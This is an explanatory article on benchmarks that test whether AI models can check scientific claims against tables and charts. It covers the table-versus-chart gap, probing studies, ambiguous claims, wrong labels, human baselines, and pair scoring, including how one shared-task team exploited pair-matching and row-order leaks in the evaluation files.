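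The search had a recall of 68.4%, so it missed the right table for nearly a third of the claims. Sentences from papers probably make poor search queries, because many tables compare the accuracy of several methods and a phrase such as "our model" does not identify any of them.

Llama-400B had the highest macro-F1 on this task, 0.77. If we treat this as an accuracy of 77% and assume that the model guessed whenever the table was missing, it must have been right about 89% of the time when it had the table:

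(0.77 − 0.316 × 0.5) / 0.684 = 0.89

If it could label 60% of the claims correctly without the table, for instance because it remembered the papers, the figure would be 85%. Either way, the search probably caused more of its errors than misreading did.

Language models would still have trouble reading tables even if search always found the right pages. *VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, separates questions that ask for a description of a table from those that ask for a comparison or analysis. With three pages retrieved for each question, nine models scored on average 24.6 points lower on comparative questions and 28.2 points lower on analytical questions than on descriptive ones. The gaps were similar when the models received exactly the right pages. Questions about tables made up 37% of the benchmark, but 62% of the questions that no model could fully answer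 even with the right pages.

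## Tables compared with charts of the same data

Researchers often publish results as a chart instead of a table. A bar chart of the parser results would have six bars, and a reader could check "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain" against it, at least roughly. Most benchmarks use tables for some claims and charts for others, so we can't tell from them whether a language model reads a chart as well as a table of the same data.

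*Format Matters* avoids this problem by testing the same claims with both. The researchers started from SciTabAlign, the cleaned-up part of SciTab, and wrote a program to draw charts from its tables. The program could handle 70 of the 136 tables. Many of the others had empty cells, and some had unclear units or text in place of scores. The 70 tables come with 162 claims, and the program drew four charts from each table:

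- a basic bar chart, in which colours distinguish the bars
- a symbol bar chart, with patterns such as slashes instead of colours
- a line chart
- a swapped chart, which exchanges methods and metrics, so that the parser chart would group its bars by test set instead of by parser

The resulting dataset is called SciTabAlign+. If a claim refers to "Table 4", the chart version says "Figure 4", but nothing else in the claim changes.

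### Models do worse with charts, and people do not

The researchers tested 12 open multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Eleven did better with tables than with charts, and the other did equally badly with both. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a macro-F1 of 86.3 on tables and 68.5 on charts, averaged over the four chart types. The type of chart mattered little, with the average score across all models ranging from 50.4 on symbol bar charts to 53.0 on basic ones.

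Two master's students judged 50 of the claims. The one who saw tables scored 94.0, and the one who saw charts scored 96.0, a difference of about one claim. With these as the human scores, the chance-adjusted scores of Qwen2.5-VL-72B are:

- tables: (86.3 − 50) / (94 − 50) = 0.83
- charts: (68.5 − 50) / (96 − 50) = 0.40

The students also mostly agreed with each other. The correlation between their answers was 0.89, which corresponds to the same label on about 47 of the 50 claims. The correlation between Qwen2.5-VL-72B's answers on tables and on basic bar charts was only 0.34, which corresponds to the same label on about two-thirds of the claims. Given its accuracy on each format, its labels would match nearly as often if its errors on the two were unrelated. It therefore gets most of the claims it misses with a chart right with a table.

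LLaVA-v1.6-34B has the largest gap between its table and chart scores, at 23.3 points. Its chart score of 33.4 is about what a model gets by giving the same answer every time, so the gap probably reflects a failure to do the task at all with image input rather than trouble with reading charts.

The models received the tables as text and the charts as images, so some of the gap could come from difficulty reading images in general. Testing the models on images of the tables as well would have separated this from any difficulty specific to charts.

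### Are the charts too crowded?

The researchers built a second dataset, ChartMimic+, by starting with charts instead of tables. The charts came from ChartMimic, a collection that pairs each chart with the Python code that draws it, and the researchers extracted the numbers from the code. Four language processing researchers corrected the resulting tables and wrote one true and one false claim for each, aiming for claims more complex than "A is better than B". This produced 152 claims about 52 bar charts and 24 line charts.

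The table shows macro-F1 for the six strongest models.

| Model | SciTabAlign+, tables | SciTabAlign+, charts | Gap | ChartMimic+, tables | ChartMimic+, charts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 21.7 | 83.3 | 87.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86.2 | 67.6 | 18.6 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 17.8 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.4 | 55.7 | 14.7 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 10.4 |
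| InternVL3-14B | 81.1 | 62.4 | 18.7 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 7.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 19.9 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 3.9 |

The gap between tables and charts is smaller for every model on ChartMimic+, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 2-point gap amounts to about three claims. These models can evidently read some charts nearly as well as tables.

One likely reason is that people designed the ChartMimic charts for readers, whereas a program generated the SciTabAlign+ charts from whole tables. A table with eight systems and five metrics becomes a chart with forty bars. If one column has accuracies near 80 and another has values near 2, the bars for the second column are barely visible. The student's score of 96 shows that the charts are legible, but crowding may hinder a model more than a person.

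The claims in the two datasets also differ. SciTabAlign+ claims describe tables, often with exact numbers that are hard to read off a bar. ChartMimic+ annotators looked at the chart as they wrote, so their claims are probably ones a reader can check by eye. The models also did better on the ChartMimic+ tables, so its claims seem easier in general. Comparing accuracy on SciTabAlign+ charts with few bars and with many would show how much crowding affects the results.

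### What happens inside the models

A model could fail on a chart because it doesn't extract the information, or because it extracts it but doesn't use it. Kumar and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes in three open models, using the 162 claims of SciTabAlign+.

A multimodal model splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text or small patches of an image. It computes activations for every token at each layer, and produces its answer from those of the last token. The study had three steps:

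1. Give the model a claim with its table or chart, and record the activations at every layer.
2. Reduce each layer to one list of numbers, h, either by taking only the last token or by averaging over all tokens.
3. Train a linear probe on 161 of the claims and have it label the remaining one. Repeat this until every claim has been left out once.

The probe computes p = σ(w · h + b), where w holds a weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability that the claim is Supported. A probe this simple should succeed only if the activations already contain the answer in an accessible form. If it succeeds on the average but not on the last token, the information is somewhere in the model but has not reached the position where the answer forms.

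| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy, tables | 67.5 | 69.1 | 80.9 |
| Model's own accuracy, basic bar charts | 66.0 | 56.2 | 68.5 |
| Last-token probe, tables (AUROC) | 72.7 | 72.2 | 83.4 |
| Last-token probe, basic bar charts (AUROC) | 61.9 | 63.3 | 72.2 |
| Averaged probe, basic bar charts (AUROC) | 88.3 | 86.8 | 88.9 |

With charts, the averaged probe does far better than the last-token probe and also beats the models themselves. InternVL3-8B labelled 56.2% of the claims correctly from basic bar charts, while a probe on its averaged activations got 82.7%. The wording of the claims can't explain the probe's accuracy, since the claim-only probes did much worse. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the information in charts but fail to use it in their answers.

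Kumar and colleagues then measured attention, which determines how much the last token draws on each other token. They divided the image tokens' share of attention by their share of all tokens. If the image makes up 80% of the tokens but receives 8% of the attention, the result is 0.1. The two Qwen models had values of only 0.04 to 0.11 at the final layer. InternVL3-8B stayed near 0.93 in most layers but still did worse on charts than either Qwen model. The researchers therefore suggest that the Qwen models don't attend to the chart when answering, and that InternVL3 attends to it but doesn't use the information. However, information from the image can move to text tokens in earlier layers, and there is no matching figure for table tokens.

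Asking the models to describe the chart before answering raised accuracy on basic bar charts by 3.7 points for InternVL3-8B but lowered it by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 20.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Kumar and colleagues attribute the decline to the models inventing chart content, but missing answers may matter more for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its macro-F1 (52.4) was well above its accuracy (45.7), which can happen on a balanced test if many responses contain no valid label. About a quarter of responses would have to lack a valid label to produce these numbers.

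### How far the probing result can be trusted

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they had only 162 claims, could study only open models, and found only correlations. A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model would answer correctly if it used that information.

The averaged probe reached an AUROC of only 65% to 70% on tables, much lower than on charts, although the models answer better from tables. The averaged probe is therefore a poor measure of how well a model has understood its evidence.

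Part of the high chart score could also come from how the data were split. SciTabAlign+ has more than two claims per table, and SciTab's false claims are small edits of true ones, so many claims probably have a near-copy with the same chart and the opposite label. Averaging over all tokens, most of which probably belong to the image, makes the representations of the two claims almost identical. If one is left out of training, the probe learns the opposite label from the other and will tend to get the left-out claim wrong. Reversing the output of a probe that is reliably wrong makes it reliably right, and Kumar and colleagues used part of the training data to set each probe's direction.

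This would explain why the averaged probe works at every layer, even the earliest, where the model has hardly begun to compare the claim with the chart. The check with shuffled labels would not reveal the problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels of near-copies. Holding out all the claims about a table together would remove the problem.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, offer more direct evidence that reading the images is not the only obstacle. With help from GPT-5.5, they described in text the visual evidence needed to check 300 claims about tables, charts and multi-panel figures, then gave Qwen3.5-4B the descriptions instead of the images. The model still labelled only 60% of all the claims correctly, and 75% of those about charts.

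### Tables and figures in SciClaimEval

SciClaimEval also covers both tables and figures, but the claims about each are different. The false examples differ as well, since annotators could swap legends only in figures, so the comparison is less controlled than in SciTabAlign+. SciClaimEval's advantages are that its figures come from published papers and that Ho and colleagues gave models the tables as images too.

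On the validation set, o4-mini scored a macro-F1 of 85.4 on tables and 78.1 on figures, and Qwen3-VL-30B scored 80.6 and 66.6. o4-mini was close to the human score on tables but more than 11 points below it on figures. Leaving out the claims that have only a Supported version hardly changes o4-mini's gap.

Bao and colleagues ran newer models on the same validation set. The table shows accuracy when a model judged each example on its own.

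| Model | Tables (%) | Figures (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 76.3 | 61.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 79.7 | 68.3 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 79.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 1.8 |

The last four models are almost equal on tables, but their figure scores range from 77.4% to 85.3%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 have small gaps because they score higher on figures. With only 265 figure examples, a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, so these two models may have no real gap. Their table scores are also close to the human level, which leaves little room for a gap.

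Bao and colleagues supplied the tables as text in addition to images. This could have inflated the gaps, but Qwen3-VL-30B had almost the same gap, 14.0 points, when Ho and colleagues gave it images alone. The shared task also suggests that text tables gave little advantage. Ho and colleagues report that three of the four teams below had slightly lower accuracy when they used JSON tables instead of images.

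| Team | Images (%) | JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SciTrue | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Black Socks | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Pro²Crast | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| TakasuLab | 86.5 | 85.0 |

Most teams had tuned their systems for images, and many of the JSON tables contain faults, so the systems might do better on text in a fairer comparison. Still, these results make it less likely that the gap in SciTabAlign+ arose mainly because its tables were text. Running GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 on SciTabAlign+ would show whether the gap between tables and charts also stays small for these models when the claims and numbers are the same.

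### Figures with many panels

Most SciClaimEval figures contain a single plot. MuSciClaims figures are harder because they often combine charts, microscope images and diagrams in several panels. Lal and colleagues tested 12 models on MuSciClaims in 2025. With three labels, o3 and o4-mini did best with a macro-F1 of 0.72, followed by InternVL3-38B with 0.70 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 0.66. There is no human score for comparison.

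Finding the right panel was one difficulty. On the biology claims, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 80% of the relevant panels, but 38% of the panels it named were irrelevant. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.47 when it had to name the panels before reasoning about them. On a sample of 101 examples, models improved when Lal and colleagues told them which panel to use, and improved more when shown only that panel. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3.5-4B, which identified the necessary evidence in 93 of 100 table examples, 87 of 100 chart examples and 69 of 100 examples with several panels.

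Models also relied heavily on captions. The table gives macro-F1 on the biology claims for models that answered directly.

| Model | Figure and caption | Caption only | Figure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o did almost as well without the figure as with it. Lal and colleagues take this as a sign that models fail to combine the two sources, but the design of the NEI examples could also explain it. Each pairs a claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper, so a model can often recognise these examples from the caption's topic. A model that recognised all of them and guessed between Supported and Refuted on the rest would score about 0.67 without reading any data.

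Telling a true claim from its altered version is harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the two different answers only about half the time, and GPT-4o did so less than a third of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested newer models on a two-label version of MuSciClaims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 79.4% of 505 test examples, GPT-5.4 on 75.3% and the older GPT-4o on 73.3%. These scores can't be compared directly with 0.72 because the chance level is different. The training and test sets together contain all 1,515 examples, including the NEI ones, and the prompt tells models to reject claims when evidence is missing, which suggests that NEI examples count as Refuted. If so, always answering Refuted would be right about 67% of the time, only 8 points below GPT-5.4's score.

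The same study trained small models to use tools, including one that has a stronger model convert a chart into text and one that enlarges part of a figure. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 61.0% to 78.6%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Qwen3.5-4B also reached 76.8% when trained on the same examples with more general image tools, so most of the gain probably came from the training rather than from converting charts into text.

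## Ambiguous claims, wrong labels and the human baseline

A benchmark counts an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the dataset's label. Usually the model has misread the evidence, but sometimes the claim has no clear answer or the label is a mistake. For example, a model that scores 78% may have misread the evidence for only 10% of the claims and lost the other 12 points on claims whose labels are arbitrary or wrong.

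### How careful readers can disagree

Suppose three people check the claim "C is substantially better than A" against the parser table. One sees that C leads by 83.1 to 81.2 in the in-domain column and answers Refuted because 1.9 points is a small lead. Another answers Supported because C makes a tenth fewer errors than A in that column (16.9% against 18.8%). The third averages the two columns, finds a lead of almost 4 points, and isn't sure. All three read the numbers correctly, but they disagree about which column the claim refers to and how large a lead has to be to count as substantial.

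"Significantly" is even harder to judge, because many scientists use the word only for results that pass a statistical test. A lead of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance with 1,000 test items but probably not with 10,000, and the table doesn't give the number of items.

If readers split evenly over a claim, a model will match the label only half the time on average. If such claims make up a share q of a benchmark and a model gets all the others right, its expected accuracy is 1 − q/2. When a fifth of the claims are like this, even a perfect reader would score about 90%.

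### What happened when researchers re-checked SciTab

To build SciTabAlign, Ho and colleagues reviewed all 868 Supported and Refuted claims in SciTab. Four coauthors did the annotation, working from each claim and its label, table and caption. They marked a claim "Good" if the table clearly supported or refuted it. Otherwise they rewrote it ("Revised") or left it alone ("Do Nothing"). They also marked the cells needed to check each Good or Revised claim.

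| Outcome | Claims | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good, kept | 372 | 43 |
| Good, but every cell marked | 66 | 8 |
| Good, but with missing values | 6 | 1 |
| Revised | 81 | 9 |
| Do Nothing | 343 | 40 |

SciTabAlign contains only the 372 claims in the first row. Of the 496 claims removed, 424 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The other 72 were clear, but Ho and colleagues dropped them for technical reasons. For example, a reader needs every number in the parser table to check the claim "All three parsers lose accuracy out of domain", so it can't be used to test whether a model can pick out the right cells.

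The annotators' notes led to a list of five kinds of ambiguity. The examples come from Ho and colleagues.

- **Table conversion errors.** In a table of accuracy by network layer, the column header "0" has merged with the value below it, so the cell reads "0 87.9".
- **Missing context.** A claim gives a result in BLEU, a measure of translation quality, but the table's columns are headed only "B" and "C".
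- **Unexpected claim types.** "Table 4 lists the EM/F1 score of different models" describes the table and reports no finding.
- **Subjective adjectives.** A claim calls a result "significant", and its truth depends on the definition of that word.
- **Unclear claims.** "It closely matches the performance of ORACLE with only 0.40% absolute difference" does not identify "it".

Ho and colleagues do not report how many claims have each problem, and some of their examples are clearer than the list suggests. In the table for the last example, the column headed "Ours" trails the Oracle column by 0.76, 0.17 and 0.26 points on three tasks, an average of 0.40. No other column comes close, so a careful reader can work out what "it" refers to. The claim in the BLEU example includes a score of 24.9, which appears in the right row under "B". Some of the removed claims were therefore difficult but answerable,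 while others, such as the one about Table 4, were trivially easy.

Deciding whether to keep or remove a claim required judgement. Ho and colleagues measured agreement between two annotators on the cells, but not on which claims were Good. Because the annotators saw the label, they may also have accepted some claims whose intended reading was obvious only once they knew the answer.

### Did the cleaning make SciTab easier?

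GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 88.4 on 100 of the cleaned claims, while GPT-4 had scored 78.2 on the original two-label set. The gap of about ten points may have causes other than unclear claims, because GPT-4o is a newer model and the two studies used different prompts and table formats. The sample of 100 is also small. If 88 answers were correct, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 80% to 93%.

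Even if the cleaning did explain the whole difference, most of the removed claims would have to be answerable. If we treat the scores as accuracies and assume that GPT-4 would also have got 88.4% of the cleaned claims right, it must have been right on about 71% of the removed ones:

(0.782 − 0.43 × 0.884) / 0.57 = 0.71

Some models have been tested on both versions, but their scores don't settle the question. In the table below, the original scores are accuracies from Zhang and colleagues, except for TAPAS-large, whose score is a macro-F1 from Lu and colleagues. The cleaned scores are macro-F1 from Ho and colleagues. All the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

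| Model | Original SciTab | Cleaned SciTab | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 88.4 | +38.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48.5 | 66.3 | +17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 53.2 | +6.0 |
| TAPAS-large | 50.3 | 51.6 | +1.3 |

The differences range from 1 to 39 points, which is far too wide for cleaning alone to explain. GPT-4o's low original score probably comes from a fault in how that study ran the model, and TAPAS scores close to chance on both versions.

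Another approach keeps the model and instructions fixed and changes the dataset. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) first gave Qwen3-32B the same simple instruction on four datasets and had it write out its reasoning. The study then used three programs to search for better instructions.

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy (%) | With the best instructions found (%) |
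|---|---|---|---|
| SciTab, uncleaned | 3 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| TabFact, complex claims | 2 | 84.5 | 86.9 |
| PubHealthTab | 3 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| MMSci | 3 | 86.5 | 87.7 |

Models score about 20 points lower on SciTab than on the other benchmarks, and better instructions barely help. The third label can't be the whole reason, since PubHealthTab, which covers public health claims, also has three. MMSci is the closest match to SciTab because its tables also come from SciGen, but a GPT model wrote its true claims. The gap between their scores probably exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because Qwen3-32B's macro-F1 on MMSci is only 61.6, far below its accuracy. This suggests that one of the labels is rare and that the model mostly misses it. Unclear claims could explain the lower scores on SciTab, but so could harder reasoning.

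Researchers could isolate the effect of cleaning by running one model with one prompt on all 868 claims and comparing its accuracy on the Good, Revised and Do Nothing groups. The 81 Revised claims would be the most informative, because researchers could test the model on both the original and revised wording of each. The table and the finding would usually stay the same, so most of the change in accuracy would come from the wording.

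### How often annotators agree

Two annotators can agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each accept half of 200 claims. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 100, or 50%. If they actually agree on 163, or 81.5%, kappa is (0.815 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.63. Kappa corrects for chance in the same way as the chance-adjusted score, but with perfect agreement in place of the human score.

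SciTab's annotators had a kappa of 0.63 when they checked true claims and their counter-claims, and 0.72 when they checked candidates for Not Enough Info (NEI). Lu and colleagues call both values substantial agreement. But in the example above, a kappa of 0.63 means that the annotators disagree on nearly one claim in five. They accepted about 40% of the NEI candidates, and at that rate a kappa of 0.72 means disagreement on roughly one in seven. Two of the paper's authors resolved errors afterwards, so the final labels should be more reliable than these figures suggest.

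But agreement within a team doesn't guarantee that outsiders will agree. The annotators had all received the same training, and may have learned to treat a word like "comparable" the same way. Ho and colleagues later applied a stricter standard to the claims and found fault with almost half of those that had passed.

For SciClaimEval, Ho and colleagues tried to exclude ambiguous claims from the start. They dropped sentences that annotators marked "Subjectively Supported" because they used terms such as "competitive". They also dropped sentences marked "Skip", which were badly formed, purely descriptive or beyond the annotator's knowledge.

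### Wrong labels in SciClaimEval

A clear claim can still have the wrong label. In SciClaimEval, this happens when an annotator edits the evidence but the claim remains true. Bao and colleagues found such cases among their system's errors, including an edit that only made a p-value more significant. For example, if a paper claims that a drug lowers blood pressure and reports p = 0.03, changing this to p = 0.003 strengthens the evidence. The claim would still be Supported, but the dataset would label it Refuted.

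The three wrong labels that the organisers confirmed in July 2026 are less than 1% of the 352 pairs in the validation set, but they were about 11% of the 28 or so errors that the team examined. For o4-mini, which got about 112 pairs wrong, they would be at most 3% of the errors. Wrong labels therefore account for a larger share of errors as models improve.

There are probably more than three wrong labels. The team checked only the pairs their system had failed. Because the system always labelled one version of each pair Refuted, it could have matched some wrong labels in pairs the team didn't check.

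The human check of SciClaimEval gives another rough estimate. Two people labelled the same 45 table examples, and another two labelled the same 35 figure examples. The first pair disagreed on 6 examples, so one of them must have been wrong on each. Their average macro-F1 of 87.9 corresponds to about 11 errors in total, so the remaining 5 or so must come from two or three examples that both people got wrong. The same calculation for the figures gives about two such examples.

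On four or five of the 80 examples, then, both people gave the same answer and the dataset's label was the other one. If they had made their errors independently, we would expect this about once. Some of these examples may just be hard, but if all of them have wrong labels, the label error rate is about 5% or 6%, and a perfect reader would score about 94% or 95%.

### How reliable are the human scores?

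Human scores show how much of a model's error might come from unclear claims and wrong labels, because people face these problems too. On SciTab, GPT-4 scored 78.2 and a person scored 92.4. Wrong labels can't easily explain this 14-point gap, since both were scored against the same labels. The 8 points the person lost could come from unclear claims, wrong labels, the person's own mistakes, or some combination. The gap suggests that most of GPT-4's errors came from the model rather than the dataset, though the person had received the same training as the dataset's annotators and may have learned conventions that GPT-4 didn't know.

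The human score is itself uncertain, however. It comes from one person and 40 claims, and 92.4 corresponds to 37 correct answers. We can calculate a 95% confidence interval with Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples. Here p is the share correct, n is the number of claims and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.925 and n = 40, this gives 0.888 ± 0.086, or about 80% to 97%. GPT-4 could therefore have been 2 to 19 points behind this person. GPT-4's chance-adjusted score would be 0.94 if the human score were 80%, and 0.60 if the human score were 97%.

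For the other human scores, the same calculation treats macro-F1 as accuracy. For scores based on two people, n is the number of examples, because both people judged the same ones.

| Test | People | Examples | Human score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTab, two labels | 1 | 40 | 92.4 | 80–97 |
| SciTab, three labels | 1 | 60 | 84.7 | 74–92 |
| SciTabAlign+, tables | 1 | 50 | 94.0 | 84–98 |
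| SciTabAlign+, charts | 1 | 50 | 96.0 | 87–99 |
| SciClaimEval, tables | 2 | 45 | 87.9 | 75–95 |
| SciClaimEval, figures | 2 | 35 | 89.6 | 75–96 |

If people could only guess on all 424 claims that Ho and colleagues found fault with, a reader who got everything else right would score about 76% on the two-label version. That is below the interval of 80% to 97% for the human score on SciTab, so most of the flawed claims must have an answer that a trained person can usually find. People also do about as well on the original claims (92.4) as on the cleaned ones (94.0), although with samples this small, a real difference of several points could go unnoticed.

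The intervals also make "near human" an imprecise description. Ho and colleagues use it for o4-mini on SciClaimEval's tables, where the model scored 81.7 on the test set. Given the interval for people, o4-mini could be anywhere from 6 points better than they are to 13 points worse. On the cleaned SciTab claims, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 88.5 in *Format Matters*, which is also inside the human interval. Neither result is enough to tell whether the model is better than people, worse or equal to them.

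These intervals account only for chance in which claims were chosen, not for differences between people, which a test with one person can't measure. The people tested were also not always experts in the field. A doctor might do better than an AI researcher on SciClaimEval's medical claims, so the human score is not an upper limit.

Better human scores would not be expensive. If people get about 90% of claims right, measuring their accuracy to within 3 points takes about 384 claims. SciTab's annotator needed an hour and a half for 40 claims, so 384 would take about 14 hours. At the hourly wage that Lu and colleagues paid, that would cost about $160 per person. Several people could label the same claims, and researchers could compare their scores with a model's on those claims.

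### Should benchmarks include vague claims?

The argument for removing vague claims is that a wrong answer to a clear claim is easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid vague expressions when it wrote claims for SciAtomicBench, so that each claim would have a definite answer. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, point out that ambiguity and half-truths are common in scientific writing, and consider learning to handle ambiguous claims an important direction for research.

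But this argument doesn't apply equally to all five kinds of ambiguity. Merged table headers result from converting the tables, not from how scientists write, so builders should repair them. Many pronouns and abbreviations are unclear only because the builder took the sentence out of its paper, and the best remedy is to supply the missing context. Lu and colleagues themselves suggest using context to resolve ambiguity.

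Keeping such claims without their context also makes the labels inconsistent. SciTab labels the claim that "it" closely matches ORACLE as Supported, but gives vague pronouns as a reason for labelling other claims NEI.

Subjective adjectives such as "substantial" remain vague even in the full paper. A benchmark needs claims that use them to test whether a model notices exaggeration, but if each claim has a single label, the score partly depends on whether the model shares one annotator's idea of what the adjective means.

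A better option would be to put these claims in a separate test and have perhaps ten people label each one. If nine of them reject "C is substantially better than A", a model that accepts it has probably made a mistake. If they split five to five, the model's most useful answer to a reviewer would be that C leads by 1.9 points in domain and 5.8 out of domain, and that the table gives no standard for "substantially".

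## Pair scoring, cell selection and leaked answers

A model can label a clear claim correctly without reading the table properly, by guessing, picking up on the claim's wording, or remembering the paper the claim came from. Benchmark builders check for this in two main ways. They change the evidence and test whether the model's answer changes too (pair scoring), and they ask the model which cells settle the claim (cell selection).

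### How pair accuracy works

Suppose an annotator swaps the row names A and C in the parser table:

| Parser | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| C | 81.2 | 64.0 |
| B | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| A | 83.1 | 69.8 |

The original table supports the claim "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain". This altered table refutes it, because C now trails A by 5.8 points. Pair accuracy is the share of such pairs in which a model labels the claim correctly for both tables. It is zero for a model that always answers Supported and about 25% for random guessing.

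Pair accuracy, which Ho and colleagues present as a new measure for SciClaimEval, is an older idea. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines "contrast consistency" the same way, as getting every example right in a set of slightly different ones.

If a model labels a fraction *a* of the examples correctly and its errors on the two versions are independent, its pair accuracy should be about *a*². The table compares this prediction with results on the SciClaimEval test set, using macro-F1 in place of accuracy.

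| Model | Macro-F1 | Predicted pair accuracy (%) | Observed pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 79.1 | 62.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 46.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 68.2 | 46.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 48.5 | 23.5 | 14.4 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 23.4 | 1.8 |

The prediction is close for o4-mini but far off for LLaVA-Mistral-7B, which gives both versions of a claim the same label nearly every time. It does use both labels across claims, since always answering Supported would give a macro-F1 of only about 34. Its answers must therefore depend on something the two versions share, such as the claim or the caption. Its macro-F1 alone would not reveal this, because the score is about what random guessing would give.

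### What pair accuracy adds

A model's accuracy on single examples limits how high or low its pair accuracy can be. On 100 pairs (200 examples), a model with o4-mini's score makes about 42 errors. That leaves 58 pairs fully correct if every error falls in a different pair, or 79 if the errors come two to a pair. In general, when accuracy a is at least 0.5, pair accuracy lies between 2a − 1 and a.

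o4-mini's 60.6% is near the bottom of this range, so its errors rarely come two to a pair. It gives the same label to both versions in about 37 of every 100 pairs and reverses the labels in only two or three. In more than a third of pairs, then, the edit did not change the model's answer.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a way to judge pair accuracy separately from accuracy. Suppose a test has n pairs and a model gets k of the 2n examples right. If every way of placing the k correct answers is equally likely, the probability of exactly c fully correct pairs is

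P(c) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, k − 2c) × 2^(k − 2c) / C(2n, k)

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The first term counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, the second counts the ways to choose the half-correct ones, and the power of 2 accounts for which half is correct. Summing P over all values up to the model's own c gives its "relative consistency", the chance that random placement would do no better.

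In one example, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% pair accuracy has a relative consistency of 93%. Another model scores higher on both measures, at 75% and 55%, but its relative consistency is only 37%. By the same calculation, o4-mini's relative consistency on SciClaimEval is less than 1%. This low score could come from a bias toward one label or from the claim's wording influencing both answers.

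Pair accuracy can't show why an answer changed. A model could score well by recognising edited images or by remembering the original numbers. Pair accuracy is also more sensitive to wrong labels than ordinary accuracy. If one pair in 100 contains one wrong label, a model that reads every table correctly loses half a percentage point of accuracy but a full point of pair accuracy.

### How teams matched the pairs

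SciClaimEval's shared task was part of NTCIR-19, the latest round in a series of research competitions run from Japan. Fourteen teams submitted 177 sets of answers. In the main subtask, a system received a claim with one table or figure and labelled the claim Supported or Refuted. In the second subtask, it received a claim with two versions of the table or figure and chose the version that supported the claim.

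The organisers withheld the field linking the two members of a pair in the test set. But both members have identical claim text, so a program can find them by looking for duplicates. Bao and colleagues, of team SciTrue, tried this on the validation set and recovered all 352 pairs.

Their system gave each version a support score between 0 and 1, then labelled the higher-scoring version Supported and the other Refuted. Suppose a model gives the original parser table a score of 0.9 and the swapped one 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would label both Supported and get the pair wrong. Comparing the scores correctly labels the swapped table Refuted.

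Comparing a claim's scores on two pieces of evidence helps because part of each score depends on the claim and not on the evidence. A model may give higher scores to any claim that sounds plausible, or lower scores to any claim containing "comparable". If q is this part, and e₁ and e₂ are the parts that depend on the evidence, the two scores are q + e₁ and q + e₂, so comparing them cancels q.

The team's results fit this explanation. When a combination of three models judged each version separately, it got 253 of the 352 pairs right, gave both versions the same label in 96, and reversed the labels in 3. Comparing the two versions' scores corrected 80 pairs, but choosing the best possible cut-off for the whole dataset gained at most half a point, apparently because the right cut-off varies from claim to claim.

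On the validation set, matching raised the pair accuracy of the team's best three-model system from 73.0% to 93.5%. Claude Fable 5's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 95.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 70.2% to 96.0%. No change of model or way of combining models raised accuracy nearly as much.

### Row order and other leaks

The validation file also listed the Supported member of each pair first, so a program could read the label from the row order. Bao and colleagues found that a program could do this by accident. Theirs reached 94.9% pair accuracy when it broke ties between equal scores by choosing the first row, and 93.5% when it broke them without using position.

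A larger effect appeared when the team showed Claude Opus 4.8 both versions together. It chose correctly 97% of the time when the supporting version came first and 82% when that version came second. The model tended to choose the first image, so the file's order inflated its accuracy. The system appeared to reach 96.9% when it used this method for the doubtful cases, and the team submitted it as a separate, labelled entry. Ho and colleagues later found that nearly all entries in the second subtask favoured the first image. Asking in both orders and accepting only consistent answers would remove much of this effect.

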